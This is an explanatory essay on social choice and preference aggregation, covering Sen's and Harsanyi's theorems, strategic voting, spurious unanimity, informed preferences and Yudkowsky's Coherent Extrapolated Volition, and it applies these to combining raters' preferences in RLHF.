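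Gibbard suggested instead that people should be able to waive their rights. If the prude uses his right not to read the book, the lewd man will use his right to read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude does better to waive his right and read the book himself, which the lewd man also prefers. But once he has the book, the prude would still rather not read it, so someone might have to watch him to enforce the bargain, and a liberal society may not want to do that.

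Robert Nozick argued that rights remove some matters from collective choice, rather than affecting the group's ranking, and that the group chooses among whatever is left. Each man decides about his own reading, so the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not. This is a more natural account of rights, but the conflict with unanimity remains, because both men would have preferred the prude to read it.

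The conflict disappears if each man cares only about his own reading. The prude then doesn't care whether the lewd man reads the book, so the lewd man can read it without going against any unanimous preference. Sen's paradox therefore matters most when people care a great deal about what others do in private.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi, who also imagined a chooser ignorant of his own identity, gave a separate argument for utilitarianism in 1955. It applies the unanimity principle to gambles as well as certain outcomes. He assumed that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. He assumed that the group's preferences have the same form and that everyone, including the group, uses the same probabilities.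 (The theorem can fail when people's beliefs differ.)

Given these assumptions, the unanimity principle forces the group's utility to be a weighted sum:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight it receives. No weight is negative and at least one is positive. The formula may also include a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking. (There must be at least one pair of gambles on which everyone has the same strict preference, since otherwise the principle would never apply.)

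An example shows why other formulas fail. Two siblings, Max and Nell, inherit a piano that they can't share.

| Outcome | Max's utility | Nell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Max gets the piano | 1 | 0 |
| Nell gets the piano | 0 | 1 |
| They sell it and split the money | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If they toss a coin for the piano, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the toss to selling. Suppose an executor scores every outcome by the utility of the worse-off sibling. The toss is certain to score 0, because one sibling ends up without the piano whoever wins, while selling scores 0.4. The executor would therefore sell the piano against the wishes of both siblings.

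The executor could instead compare the siblings' *expected* utilities and score the toss at 0.5. That respects their agreement, but it makes the toss better than either of its possible results, which violates expected utility theory. A weighted sum avoids both problems. With equal weights, the toss and each way of awarding the piano score 1, and selling scores 0.8.

Some critics think the executor's second method is right, because a coin toss gives both siblings a fair chance and simply handing the piano to one of them does not. If they are right, the assumption to reject is that a group's preferences must follow expected utility theory.

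Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, but Sen objected that the utilities in the formula describe people's choices between gambles and need not measure anyone's well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being directly and found that each person's utility was the square root of their well-being. Giving two people 50 units of well-being each would produce the same total as giving one of them 100 and the other nothing, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But the utilities add up to about 14.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. A group that used Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would therefore prefer the equal division, so it would not be ranking the options by total well-being.

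Harsanyi's defenders can deny that this case is possible by arguing that a person's choices between gambles are the best measure we have of how much better one outcome is for her than another. On this view, someone who prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing shows that 50 is more than half as good for her as 100. This view might be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. The unanimity principle permits a weight of 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else, which would make that person a dictator. Counting people equally requires a further moral premise and a way to compare their utilities.

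### When a voter gains by misreporting

All these rules assume that the group knows what its members prefer, but voters sometimes have reason to misreport their preferences. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that uses voters' rankings, without chance, to choose a single winner when at least three options could win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator or there are cases in which a voter gets a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

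The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that uses the Borda count. Three voters rank four options, and each option gets 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a last. The true rankings are:

- Voter 1: A, B, C, D
- Voter 2: B, A, C, D
- Voter 3: B, A, C, D

B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if Voter 1 claims to rank B last (A, C, D, B), B drops to 9 points and A wins. No voter has changed their relative ranking of A and B, so this also shows that the Borda count violates independence.

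The false ballot also hides a unanimous preference. All three voters prefer B to C, but Voter 1 now ranks C above B. The group can respect every unanimous preference on the ballots and still be unable to tell that one is missing.

When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his method was for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method in the fifteenth century, wanted voters to swear an oath first.

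The theorem shows that voters sometimes have an opportunity to gain by lying, but it doesn't show that they often take it. Voter 1 needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and the plan fails if they respond by putting A last. We would need evidence to know whether people who rate AI outputs behave strategically. With two options, voters can never gain by lying under majority rule. The same is true of a lottery that adopts a random voter's ranking, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the group then adopts the ranking on it.

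### Do these theorems rule out an AI system aligned with everyone?

Mishra applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra treats raters as voters and AI outputs as the options. The theorems are relevant because training on several people's preferences requires some way to combine them. But Mishra proves no new theorem about RLHF, and the conclusion depends on how well the existing theorems' assumptions fit RLHF.

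Arrow's theorem doesn't support Mishra's inference that no unique voting rule can train an AI system while treating all raters equally, because the theorem is not about uniqueness. Majority voting and the Borda count both treat raters equally, and each breaks a different one of Arrow's conditions. A developer therefore has to decide which condition to give up, and the answer may depend on the task. For example, a reward model's scores can't form a cycle, so if the model has to handle every possible preference profile, it must break independence, the unanimity principle or non-dictatorship.

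Mishra is right that the choice of rule can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting selects output 2, which has the most first places, not output 1 as Mishra says. Output 1 would win if the group eliminated output 3 and transferred its votes. The preferences also form a Condorcet cycle, so no output beats both of the others in pairwise votes.

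Mishra's example of Sen's paradox does not produce the paradox. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and a neutral statement. From best to worst, Rater A ranks them neutral, fascist, not fascist, and Rater B ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. Mishra argues that respecting the raters' rights puts "neutral" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "neutral", which leads to an inconsistency. But the group can choose "not fascist". That choice violates neither claimed right, and because it is Rater B's favourite, there is no other statement that both raters prefer to it. Sen's conflict would arise if Rater B also preferred "fascist" to "not fascist". Sen's theorem is still correct, because it only requires that *some* preferences produce a conflict.

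For the same reason, the theorem can't support Mishra's claim that any AI system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved that no rule can respect unanimity and two people's rights for *every* possible set of preferences, but a rule may still do so for the preferences people actually have. If all users happened to want the same thing, a system could satisfy all of them. Even when there is a conflict, the theorem allows a system to respect one person's rights in full, as Mishra acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

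Sen's theorem also concerns a single outcome for the whole group, whereas an AI system can give different answers to different people. If one user wants blunt medical advice and another wants gentle advice, the system can give each what they prefer. This removes the conflict only if users don't care what the system tells other people, and many probably would care about dangerous advice or political claims. Mishra recommends building systems for particular groups of users, which helps if users care only about their own conversations but may not help if they also care about other people's.

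Mishra also recommends that developers publish the rule they use to combine raters' preferences. This would be useful even if universal alignment were possible, because two companies could collect identical preferences and train their systems to behave differently. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into a collective choice, and use conditions like Arrow's to evaluate it. A developer could then test whether a system respects unanimous preferences, and which other conditions it breaks, before deciding whether those failures matter for the system's purpose.

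## What if people agree for incompatible reasons?

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. But people often disagree about what is likely, so two people can make the same choice because they expect different results. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel.

### A duel that both men want

Two gentlemen, whom we can call Percy and Rupert, have agreed to fight at dawn, though either can still back out. One will win and the other will die. Their utilities are:

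| Outcome | Percy | Rupert |
|---|---|---|
| Percy wins | 1 | −5 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |
| Rupert wins | −5 | 1 |

If Percy thinks he will win with probability *p*, his expected utility from fighting is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5

This is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Rupert's payoffs are symmetric, so he also has to be more than 83% sure of winning. In the example, each man puts his own chances at 85% or more. At exactly 85%, fighting is worth 0.1 to each and staying home is worth 0, so both prefer to fight.

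They can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. No shared belief would make both of them want to fight, either. If they agreed that Percy would win with probability *p*, the duel would be worth 6*p* − 5 to Percy and 1 − 6*p* to Rupert, so Percy would want to fight only if *p* were above 5/6, and Rupert only if it were below 1/6. The two values always add up to −4, since the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5.

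The unanimity principle nevertheless requires the group to rank the duel above no duel, because both men do. Gilboa and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

### Must people share their reasons?

The duel is a case of spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice only because their differences in beliefs and tastes cancel out. Percy and Rupert want opposite results and expect opposite results. The term comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015).

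Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor country, with old traditions of farming and handicraft, and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens think that goods and people will pour across the bridge and sweep away a backward way of life, which they would welcome. The others think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so the bridge will bring a little convenience and leave their cherished traditions alone. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this unanimous support as a reason to build it:

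1. An official who ranks one option above another on a group's behalf needs a reason.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason. They may be expressing a mere taste, or may have overlooked some of the consequences.
3. Under the unanimity principle, the official can consider only people's preferences and their reasons for them.
4. So the official's reason has to come from the people's own reasons. If those conflict, the official must choose between them, and the principle provides no way to do so.

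The bridge may still be a good idea. Mongin concludes only that the citizens' agreement doesn't settle whether it is. He assumes that they are rational and can explain their preferences, so the problem isn't that some of them are confused.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, since many people think that the wishes of those who will live with a decision do matter in themselves. Mongin also extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want only the first effect and "sentimentalists" want only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants is worth the one it doesn't. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too, but it looks more like an ordinary compromise, because each group correctly foresees the result and prefers it to having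 no bridge. When the groups disagree about what the bridge will do, at least one is mistaken and may regret its choice, which is a good reason to confine the objection to conflicting beliefs.

The painkiller survey could have the same problem. One rater may choose answer A because she expects its warnings to frighten readers off a drug she thinks people overuse. Another may choose it because he expects the warnings to reassure nervous readers, who will then take the drug and get relief. They want different outcomes, and at most one of them is right about how the warnings affect a typical reader.

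### Why Harsanyi's theorem breaks

When everyone agrees on the probabilities, as with a coin toss, Harsanyi's reasoning still applies, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If Percy and Rupert each have a weight of 1, the group values either man's victory at −4 and no duel at 0. The group therefore ranks the duel below no duel whatever it believes about who will win, which violates the unanimity principle.

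Unequal weights can make the group prefer the duel only if one man has nearly all the weight. Suppose the weights add up to 1, Percy's is *w*, and the group adopts his belief that he has an 85% chance of winning. The duel is then worth 4.2*w* − 4.1 to the group, so it prefers the duel only if Percy has more than 97.6% of the weight. If the loser's utility were −5.6 instead of −5, both men would still slightly prefer to fight, but Percy would need 99.8% of the weight. The closer the men are to indifference, the closer Percy must be to a dictator for the group to prefer the duel. If the group instead compromises on beliefs and puts each man's chances at 50%, the original duel is worth −2 to it whatever the weights, so it still rejects the duel.

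Mongin proved a general version of this result in 1995. Suppose that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Under some technical conditions, the group can then satisfy the unanimity principle only by copying either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. It cannot satisfy a stronger form of the principle, which also covers cases where some or all members are indifferent.

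The proof must apply the principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, as Mongin explains, so excluding spurious agreements blocks it. In the duel, the genuine agreements about coin tosses determine how the group adds up utilities. The spurious agreement about fighting then requires a ranking that no such sum can produce unless one man has nearly all the weight.

Most writers respond by giving up the unanimity principle, because they regard maximising expected utility as a requirement of rationality. Mongin points out that they still have to show that this requirement applies to groups. Those who thought Max and Nell should toss a coin for the piano already had grounds to doubt that it does. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022), the economist Yves Sprumont keeps the full unanimity principle and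 accepts that the group no longer maximises expected utility.

### Applying the principle only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility but restrict the principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. This includes a coin toss but not the duel. If all members are indifferent between two options that qualify, the group must be indifferent too.

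Gilboa and colleagues prove that this principle about agreed probabilities holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. (Further conditions are needed to stop the group from giving some members zero or negative weight.) The principle therefore restricts what the group can believe even when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. By the principle, the group must be indifferent too, so it must also consider the event 50% likely. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of its members' probabilities for that event.

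Unanimous beliefs can also mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each person how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew a white one. If both say 10%, a weighted average of their answers is 10% too. But the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and therefore certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would realise this too and change their minds.

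Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, raises another difficulty with averaging probabilities, which appears when the group learns something new. In his version of the duel, Percy's utilities are unchanged but Rupert doesn't mind dying, so Rupert's utility is 0 if Percy wins and 1 if he wins himself. Percy will win only if he is the stronger man and Rupert doesn't have a better weapon. The men's beliefs are:

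| | Percy is stronger | Rupert is stronger | Rupert has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Rupert's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both men then learn that Rupert does not have a better weapon. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, here means crossing out the last column and scaling up the other two until they total 100%. Applied to the group's averages, it gives Percy an 83% chance of winning, and the group favours a duel. But if each man revises his own beliefs before the group averages them, Percy's chance is only 72%, and the group opposes a duel. The group's preference therefore depends on whether it averages before or after the men revise their beliefs.

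Dietrich still combines utilities as a weighted sum, but combines beliefs with a geometric average. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to total 100%. Percy's chance after the news is then 80%, whichever step comes first. The order doesn't matter because crossing out one possibility leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, and the geometric average depends only on those ratios. Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possibilities, this is the only kind of rule that lets a group maximise expected utility, revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, respond smoothly to changes in its members' preferences, and satisfy a very weak unanimity principle.

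Dietrich's unanimity principle applies only when the members agree about the probability of everything, because people can share a belief for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone opposes Brexit because they believe it will harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and are truthful. Others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and are wrong. He calls such agreement "indirectly" spurious.

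The urn example shows both the appeal and the weakness of geometric averaging. Of the four possible combinations of draws, each person who drew a white ball gives zero probability to the two in which their own ball was black. Multiplying the probabilities eliminates every combination except two white balls, which is the right answer. But if the observer asks only whether the total is odd or even, both people say 10% for even, so their geometric average is also 10%. The result can therefore depend on how finely the question divides the possibilities. Geometric averaging also lets any member with positive weight rule out a possibility for the whole group, which works well if that member has seen the ball but badly if he is merely stubborn.

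Pivato and Tchouante doubt that a single theorem should settle both the evidential question of what a group believes and the ethical question of how it weighs people's interests. They propose a weak unanimity principle that makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities but does not determine its beliefs. This separation makes sense for the painkiller answers, because a developer can ask the public how to weigh safety against freedom and still rely on a pharmacist for the dose, without averaging the pharmacist's opinion with everyone else's.

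### Could any shared belief justify the choice?

Insisting on agreed probabilities would exclude many sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a more permissive test and compare three cases:

- **Fruit.** Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas. Each has one of both, and they swap so that each gets two of their favourite.
- **Oil.** Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They bet a dollar each on it.
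- **A start-up.** Agnes has an idea that will make $10 million if it works and lose $1 million if it doesn't. She puts its chances at 90% but can't afford the risk. Barry, an investor, puts them at only 30%, but offers the $1 million in return for half the profit.

Their no-betting condition requires that everyone involved in a change prefer it given their actual beliefs, and that they would all prefer it under at least one shared belief. The fruit swap passes because the traders differ only in their tastes, which Gilboa and colleagues say cannot be wrong. The start-up passes because both parties would want the deal if they shared either Agnes's belief or Barry's. Even at 30%, Barry expects to gain $800,000. The oil bet fails because Bill loses whatever Ann wins, so no shared belief could lead both to expect a profit. The duel, in which someone also dies, fails for the same reason.

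A regulator can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes. The regulator only needs to know that people want the deal and how they value the possible results, and can then look for a single belief that would justify the deal for all of them. That belief doesn't have to be close to anyone's actual belief. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so perhaps all of them are.

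The test accepts any shared belief, even one that nobody holds, and this creates a loophole. Suppose we add a possibility to the duel in which both pistols jam and the men become lifelong friends, giving each a utility of 100. Both are certain that this won't happen, so they still want to fight for the original reasons. But if both believed it would probably happen, they would both want the duel, so the duel now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and say that anyone using their definition must choose the list of possibilities with care. A rival proposal by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong closes the loophole by considering only people's actual beliefs and mixtures of them, but the truth may lie outside that range.

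Gilboa and colleagues designed the condition for trades that people can make separately. An official can use it to decide whether to endorse a preference that everyone already has, but it doesn't rank all the options when a country must decide whether to go to war or build nuclear power stations. For such decisions, they consider a combined set of utilities and probabilities more suitable.

### Agreement among people who share the same doubts

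*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, December 2025) shows that the trouble caused by conflicting beliefs can return even when people have the same beliefs, if they are unsure which probability is right. In the paper's example, two politicians with opposed ideologies are considering a reform. Depending on international events, the reform will give one of them a utility of 30 and the other −70, or the reverse. Keeping the present policy gives each 0. Both think the chance of events favouring the first politician could be anything from 20% to 80%.

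Each politician judges one policy to be at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every plausible probability. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 80% and −50 if it is 20%, so she can't rank the two policies. Her rival can't either, because the rival's expectations are reversed.

Kurata and Nakamura then consider a principle that takes account of such reservations. If nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, the group must not either. The two politicians share a set of beliefs, and each relies on a different part of it, but neither judges the present policy to be at least as good as the reform. Under the principle, then, the group must not judge it so. Yet the politicians' expected utilities from the reform add up to −40 at every probability, so a group that weighted them equally should judge the present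 policy to be at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are varied enough, a group that obeys the principle can give weight to more than one person's tastes only when all those people share a single exact probability.

The result extends the problem of spurious unanimity to cases where everyone is unsure, but it relies on a principle much less compelling than ordinary unanimity, which requires nothing here because neither politician has endorsed the reform. Kurata and Nakamura avoid the conflict by applying their principle only when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. The group must then keep a wide enough range of beliefs to reflect its members' doubts. Suppose the reform would give both politicians 30 in one situation and −70 in the other, so it is worthwhile only if the good situation is at least 70% likely. One politician puts that probability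 between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%. Neither can call the reform at least as good as the present policy, so the group may not do so by adopting 80% as its only belief.

### Are people entitled to act on their own beliefs?

These restrictions allow an official to disregard something that everyone wants. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks whether society should ever stop two investors from betting against each other when both know they are betting only because their beliefs differ, and nobody else is made worse off. Stopping them would be paternalistic, since it would override their judgement about their own affairs for their own good.

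This is a strong argument for letting Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil. Each knows that the other disagrees, only they can lose, and an official has no obviously better forecast. Their consent makes the bet permissible, but it doesn't make the bet good for both of them. Whatever one wins, the other loses, so their agreement is no evidence that the bet benefits them as a pair.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. An airline might buy the same oil contract as Ann to protect itself against expensive fuel, and Duffie questions whether regulators could tell the two trades apart. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) explains that having to work out customers' motives would slow trading and make it harder for people to manage risk, so a policy meant to reduce risk might increase it.

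There is also a formal argument against regulating trades on the basis of beliefs. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- The regulator doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If the regulator doesn't object to several unrelated trades of that kind, it doesn't object to combining them.
- If the regulator doesn't object to a combination of two unrelated trades, it doesn't object to either one alone.

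The only policy that satisfies all three is to allow every trade. A defender of the no-betting condition can reject the third. If Agnes and Barry add a one-dollar bet on oil to their start-up deal, the package passes the no-betting test because the expected profit from the start-up is much larger than the bet, but that is no reason to approve of the bet by itself.

Appealing to people's own beliefs is also less convincing when someone else bears the loss if they are wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler are particularly concerned about pension funds that bet against each other, where employees may lose their savings because of the fund managers' conflicting beliefs.

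Ann and Bill can each act on their own beliefs by taking opposite sides of a bet, but the citizens in Mongin's example will all live with the same bridge. If it brings in a flood of imports, those who wanted to preserve their traditions will lose them, whatever they expected when they supported it. An official can respect everyone's beliefs and still not know which group is right about the bridge. But an official who refused to build it would be going against every citizen, and would need a better reason than their disagreement about its effects. Unanimous support may give the government the authority to build, even though it is poor evidence that the bridge will be good for the country. Mongin allows for this by separating the unanimity principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people.

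The official could also tell each group what the other expects and ask again. If all the citizens still want the bridge, they are in much the same position as Duffie's investors, who know they disagree and choose to go ahead.

That remedy requires knowing people's reasons, which their choices may not reveal. Dietrich notes that beliefs cannot be identified from preferences alone if the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances. Suppose a woman will pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. This could be because she thinks rain is 60% likely, or because she thinks it is 50% likely but values money one and a half times as much on wet days, when she needs a taxi. Some theorists conclude that talk of spurious unanimity is meaningless, because only choices are observable. Others conclude that any unanimous choice might be spurious. The obvious response is to ask people for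 their reasons, though they may not always report them accurately.

In the painkiller survey, the developer could ask raters what they expect the warnings to do, then test the two answers on readers. If the warnings discourage people from taking the drug, the rater who hoped they would reassure nervous readers no longer has that reason for choosing A.

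## Would agreement among better-informed people be a better guide?

All 50 guests at a summer wedding prefer the lemonade to the bottled water. The caterer made the lemonade with well water, and nobody knows the well contains dangerous bacteria. Unlike the two duellists, the guests share the same tastes and beliefs, since they all like lemonade and think this lemonade is safe. Applying the unanimity principle only where people agree on the probabilities would therefore not protect them.

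Inviting 500 more guests wouldn't help either. They would choose the lemonade whether or not the well was clean, so their agreement is no evidence that the lemonade is better for them. A single laboratory test would be better evidence than all 500 choices. If the host read out the result, everyone would presumably switch to water, and they would then agree because of a true belief.

Large populations share false beliefs too. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which the typical person in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated and overestimates the rate of extreme poverty.

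One remedy is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they had the relevant facts and experience and reasoned clearly. In Mill's early version, competent judges with experience settled the question for everyone else. Later philosophers asked what each person, if informed, would want for themselves.

### From actual to informed preferences

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, holds that the final test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own preferences, but he accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He therefore separates a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour reveals, and they may result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned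 with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi thinks that only true preferences should count towards the good of society. A host who poured away the lemonade would override every guest's manifest preference to satisfy their true one.

Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are among a person's true preferences. Suppose nine villagers would enjoy seeing a tenth humiliated, and no fact about the tenth would change their minds. Harsanyi would ignore their agreement because he thinks our duties to other people come from general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. He may well be right, but this is a moral premise that he adds to people's preferences. So even in his theory, agreement among well-informed people is not enough to show that something is good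 for a society.

The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing each desire by confronting the person with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a man has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four. His fear fails the test if it would fade as he kept reminding himself how seldom dogs bite. Brandt wanted the outcome to depend on psychology, so that nobody had to decide in advance which desires deserved to survive.

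It matters which facts the person gets. Loeb (1995), quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of this debate, objects to limiting them to the science of the person's own time, because what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on when she lived. Before anyone knew about bacteria, the guests' preference for the lemonade would have passed this test, but the lemonade would still have made them ill.

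Peter Railton's version, from 1986, treats the fully informed self as an adviser. On this view, my good is what I would want my actual self to want if I fully and vividly understood my situation and made no errors of reasoning. This solves a problem with copying the informed self's desires. A traveller who knew everything about a city would not want a map for herself, but she would want her lost self to buy one.

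Informed preferences can also include things a person has never thought of wanting. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Even a large survey of such people's actual preferences would show no demand for pineapple.

### Can one adviser understand every life?

It is easy to imagine a wedding guest who knows about the bacteria. It is much harder to imagine a person who knows what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her, which a fully informed adviser would need to know before recommending one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the whole approach unworkable. He considers several ways in which the adviser might learn about the lives:

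1. **From descriptions.** The adviser reads about each life without living it. But some things may be impossible to understand without experiencing them.
2. **One after another.** The adviser lives each life and remembers the earlier ones. But someone who remembers being a famous singer can't find out what it is like to be a farmer who has never left the valley.
3. **With amnesia.** The adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But she may have judged the same life differently at different stages, and she now needs some way to decide which judgement to trust.

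According to Sobel, whom Murphy (1999) quotes, the limits these theories remove are part of what lets people value things as they do. The farmer may love the valley partly because he knows nowhere else.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the standpoint that such an adviser would need a "birds-eye point of view". One of her two objections, according to a review by Norlin (1995), is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to have a friend who constantly points out your faults. If the actual person has no empathy, she may not care about the adviser's empathetic advice, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would want.

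Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity changes who you are, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. A normal person needs a certain kind of character to appreciate either life fully. To appreciate both, the adviser would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

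Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, so they might not affect a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Murphy makes a similar point about Sobel. Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa, whose replies are collected in *Against utilitarianism*, question how much the adviser needs. Campbell argues that her ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as our comparisons of ice creams are. Tupa argues that she can judge a life from facts about it, without seeing it from the inside.

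These replies are persuasive for most practical questions. A person can know that the guests would rather not be ill without living 50 lives, and a rater can learn the safe dose of a painkiller without becoming a different person. The replies are less persuasive when the choice would change what people care about. If a developer asked whether people should rely on AI companions for friendship, people who grew up with such companions and people who grew up without them might each understand something the others had missed. Even one person's informed selves might then disagree with each other, so agreement among everyone's informed selves seems unlikely.

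### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea of informed preferences to the whole of humanity. He asks what goal to give an AI system far more capable than any human. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that handing him box A would not help him.

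For a more complicated question, the prediction has to assume a bigger change in Fred. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI system predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The first two conditions correct mistakes like Fred's. The third concerns desires that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people form their views by talking to one another, which a prediction about someone thinking alone would leave out.

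Three quantities describe how far to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B, which he would accept at once, and longer for a wish he might need years of education to accept.

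Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, because the system may act even if some people object. The strength and clarity of preferences also matter. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%. He gives no formula, but if strengths were simply added up, 10 opponents who each cared with a strength of 8 would outweigh 60 supporters who each cared with a strength of 1, by 80 to 60.

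That sum requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow thought made no sense. Harsanyi defends such comparisons. He argues that we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and by assuming that people's basic reactions are otherwise much alike. He admits that no observation could directly test this assumption.

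Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to stop something than to start it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The system should need more agreement the more specific the future it would steer people towards.

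Later in the same essay, he worries that these rules would make the first version of the system too hard to replace, because any large improvement might need "unrealistic unanimity". He therefore treats them mainly as guesses about what would make a society pleasant to live in, which a better system might or might not include. The example of the 10% and the 60% shows what he meant by coherence, but it is not a settled part of the design.

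### Would the wishes converge?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that extrapolated wishes would agree more than actual ones. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would disown. He also thinks that goodwill adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't, because two hostile peoples want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, want compatible things.

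These reasons don't show that all disagreement would disappear. Two people who know exactly what an animal feels may still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat it. Yudkowsky accepts this and says there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, in which case the system should fail safely rather than invent an answer.

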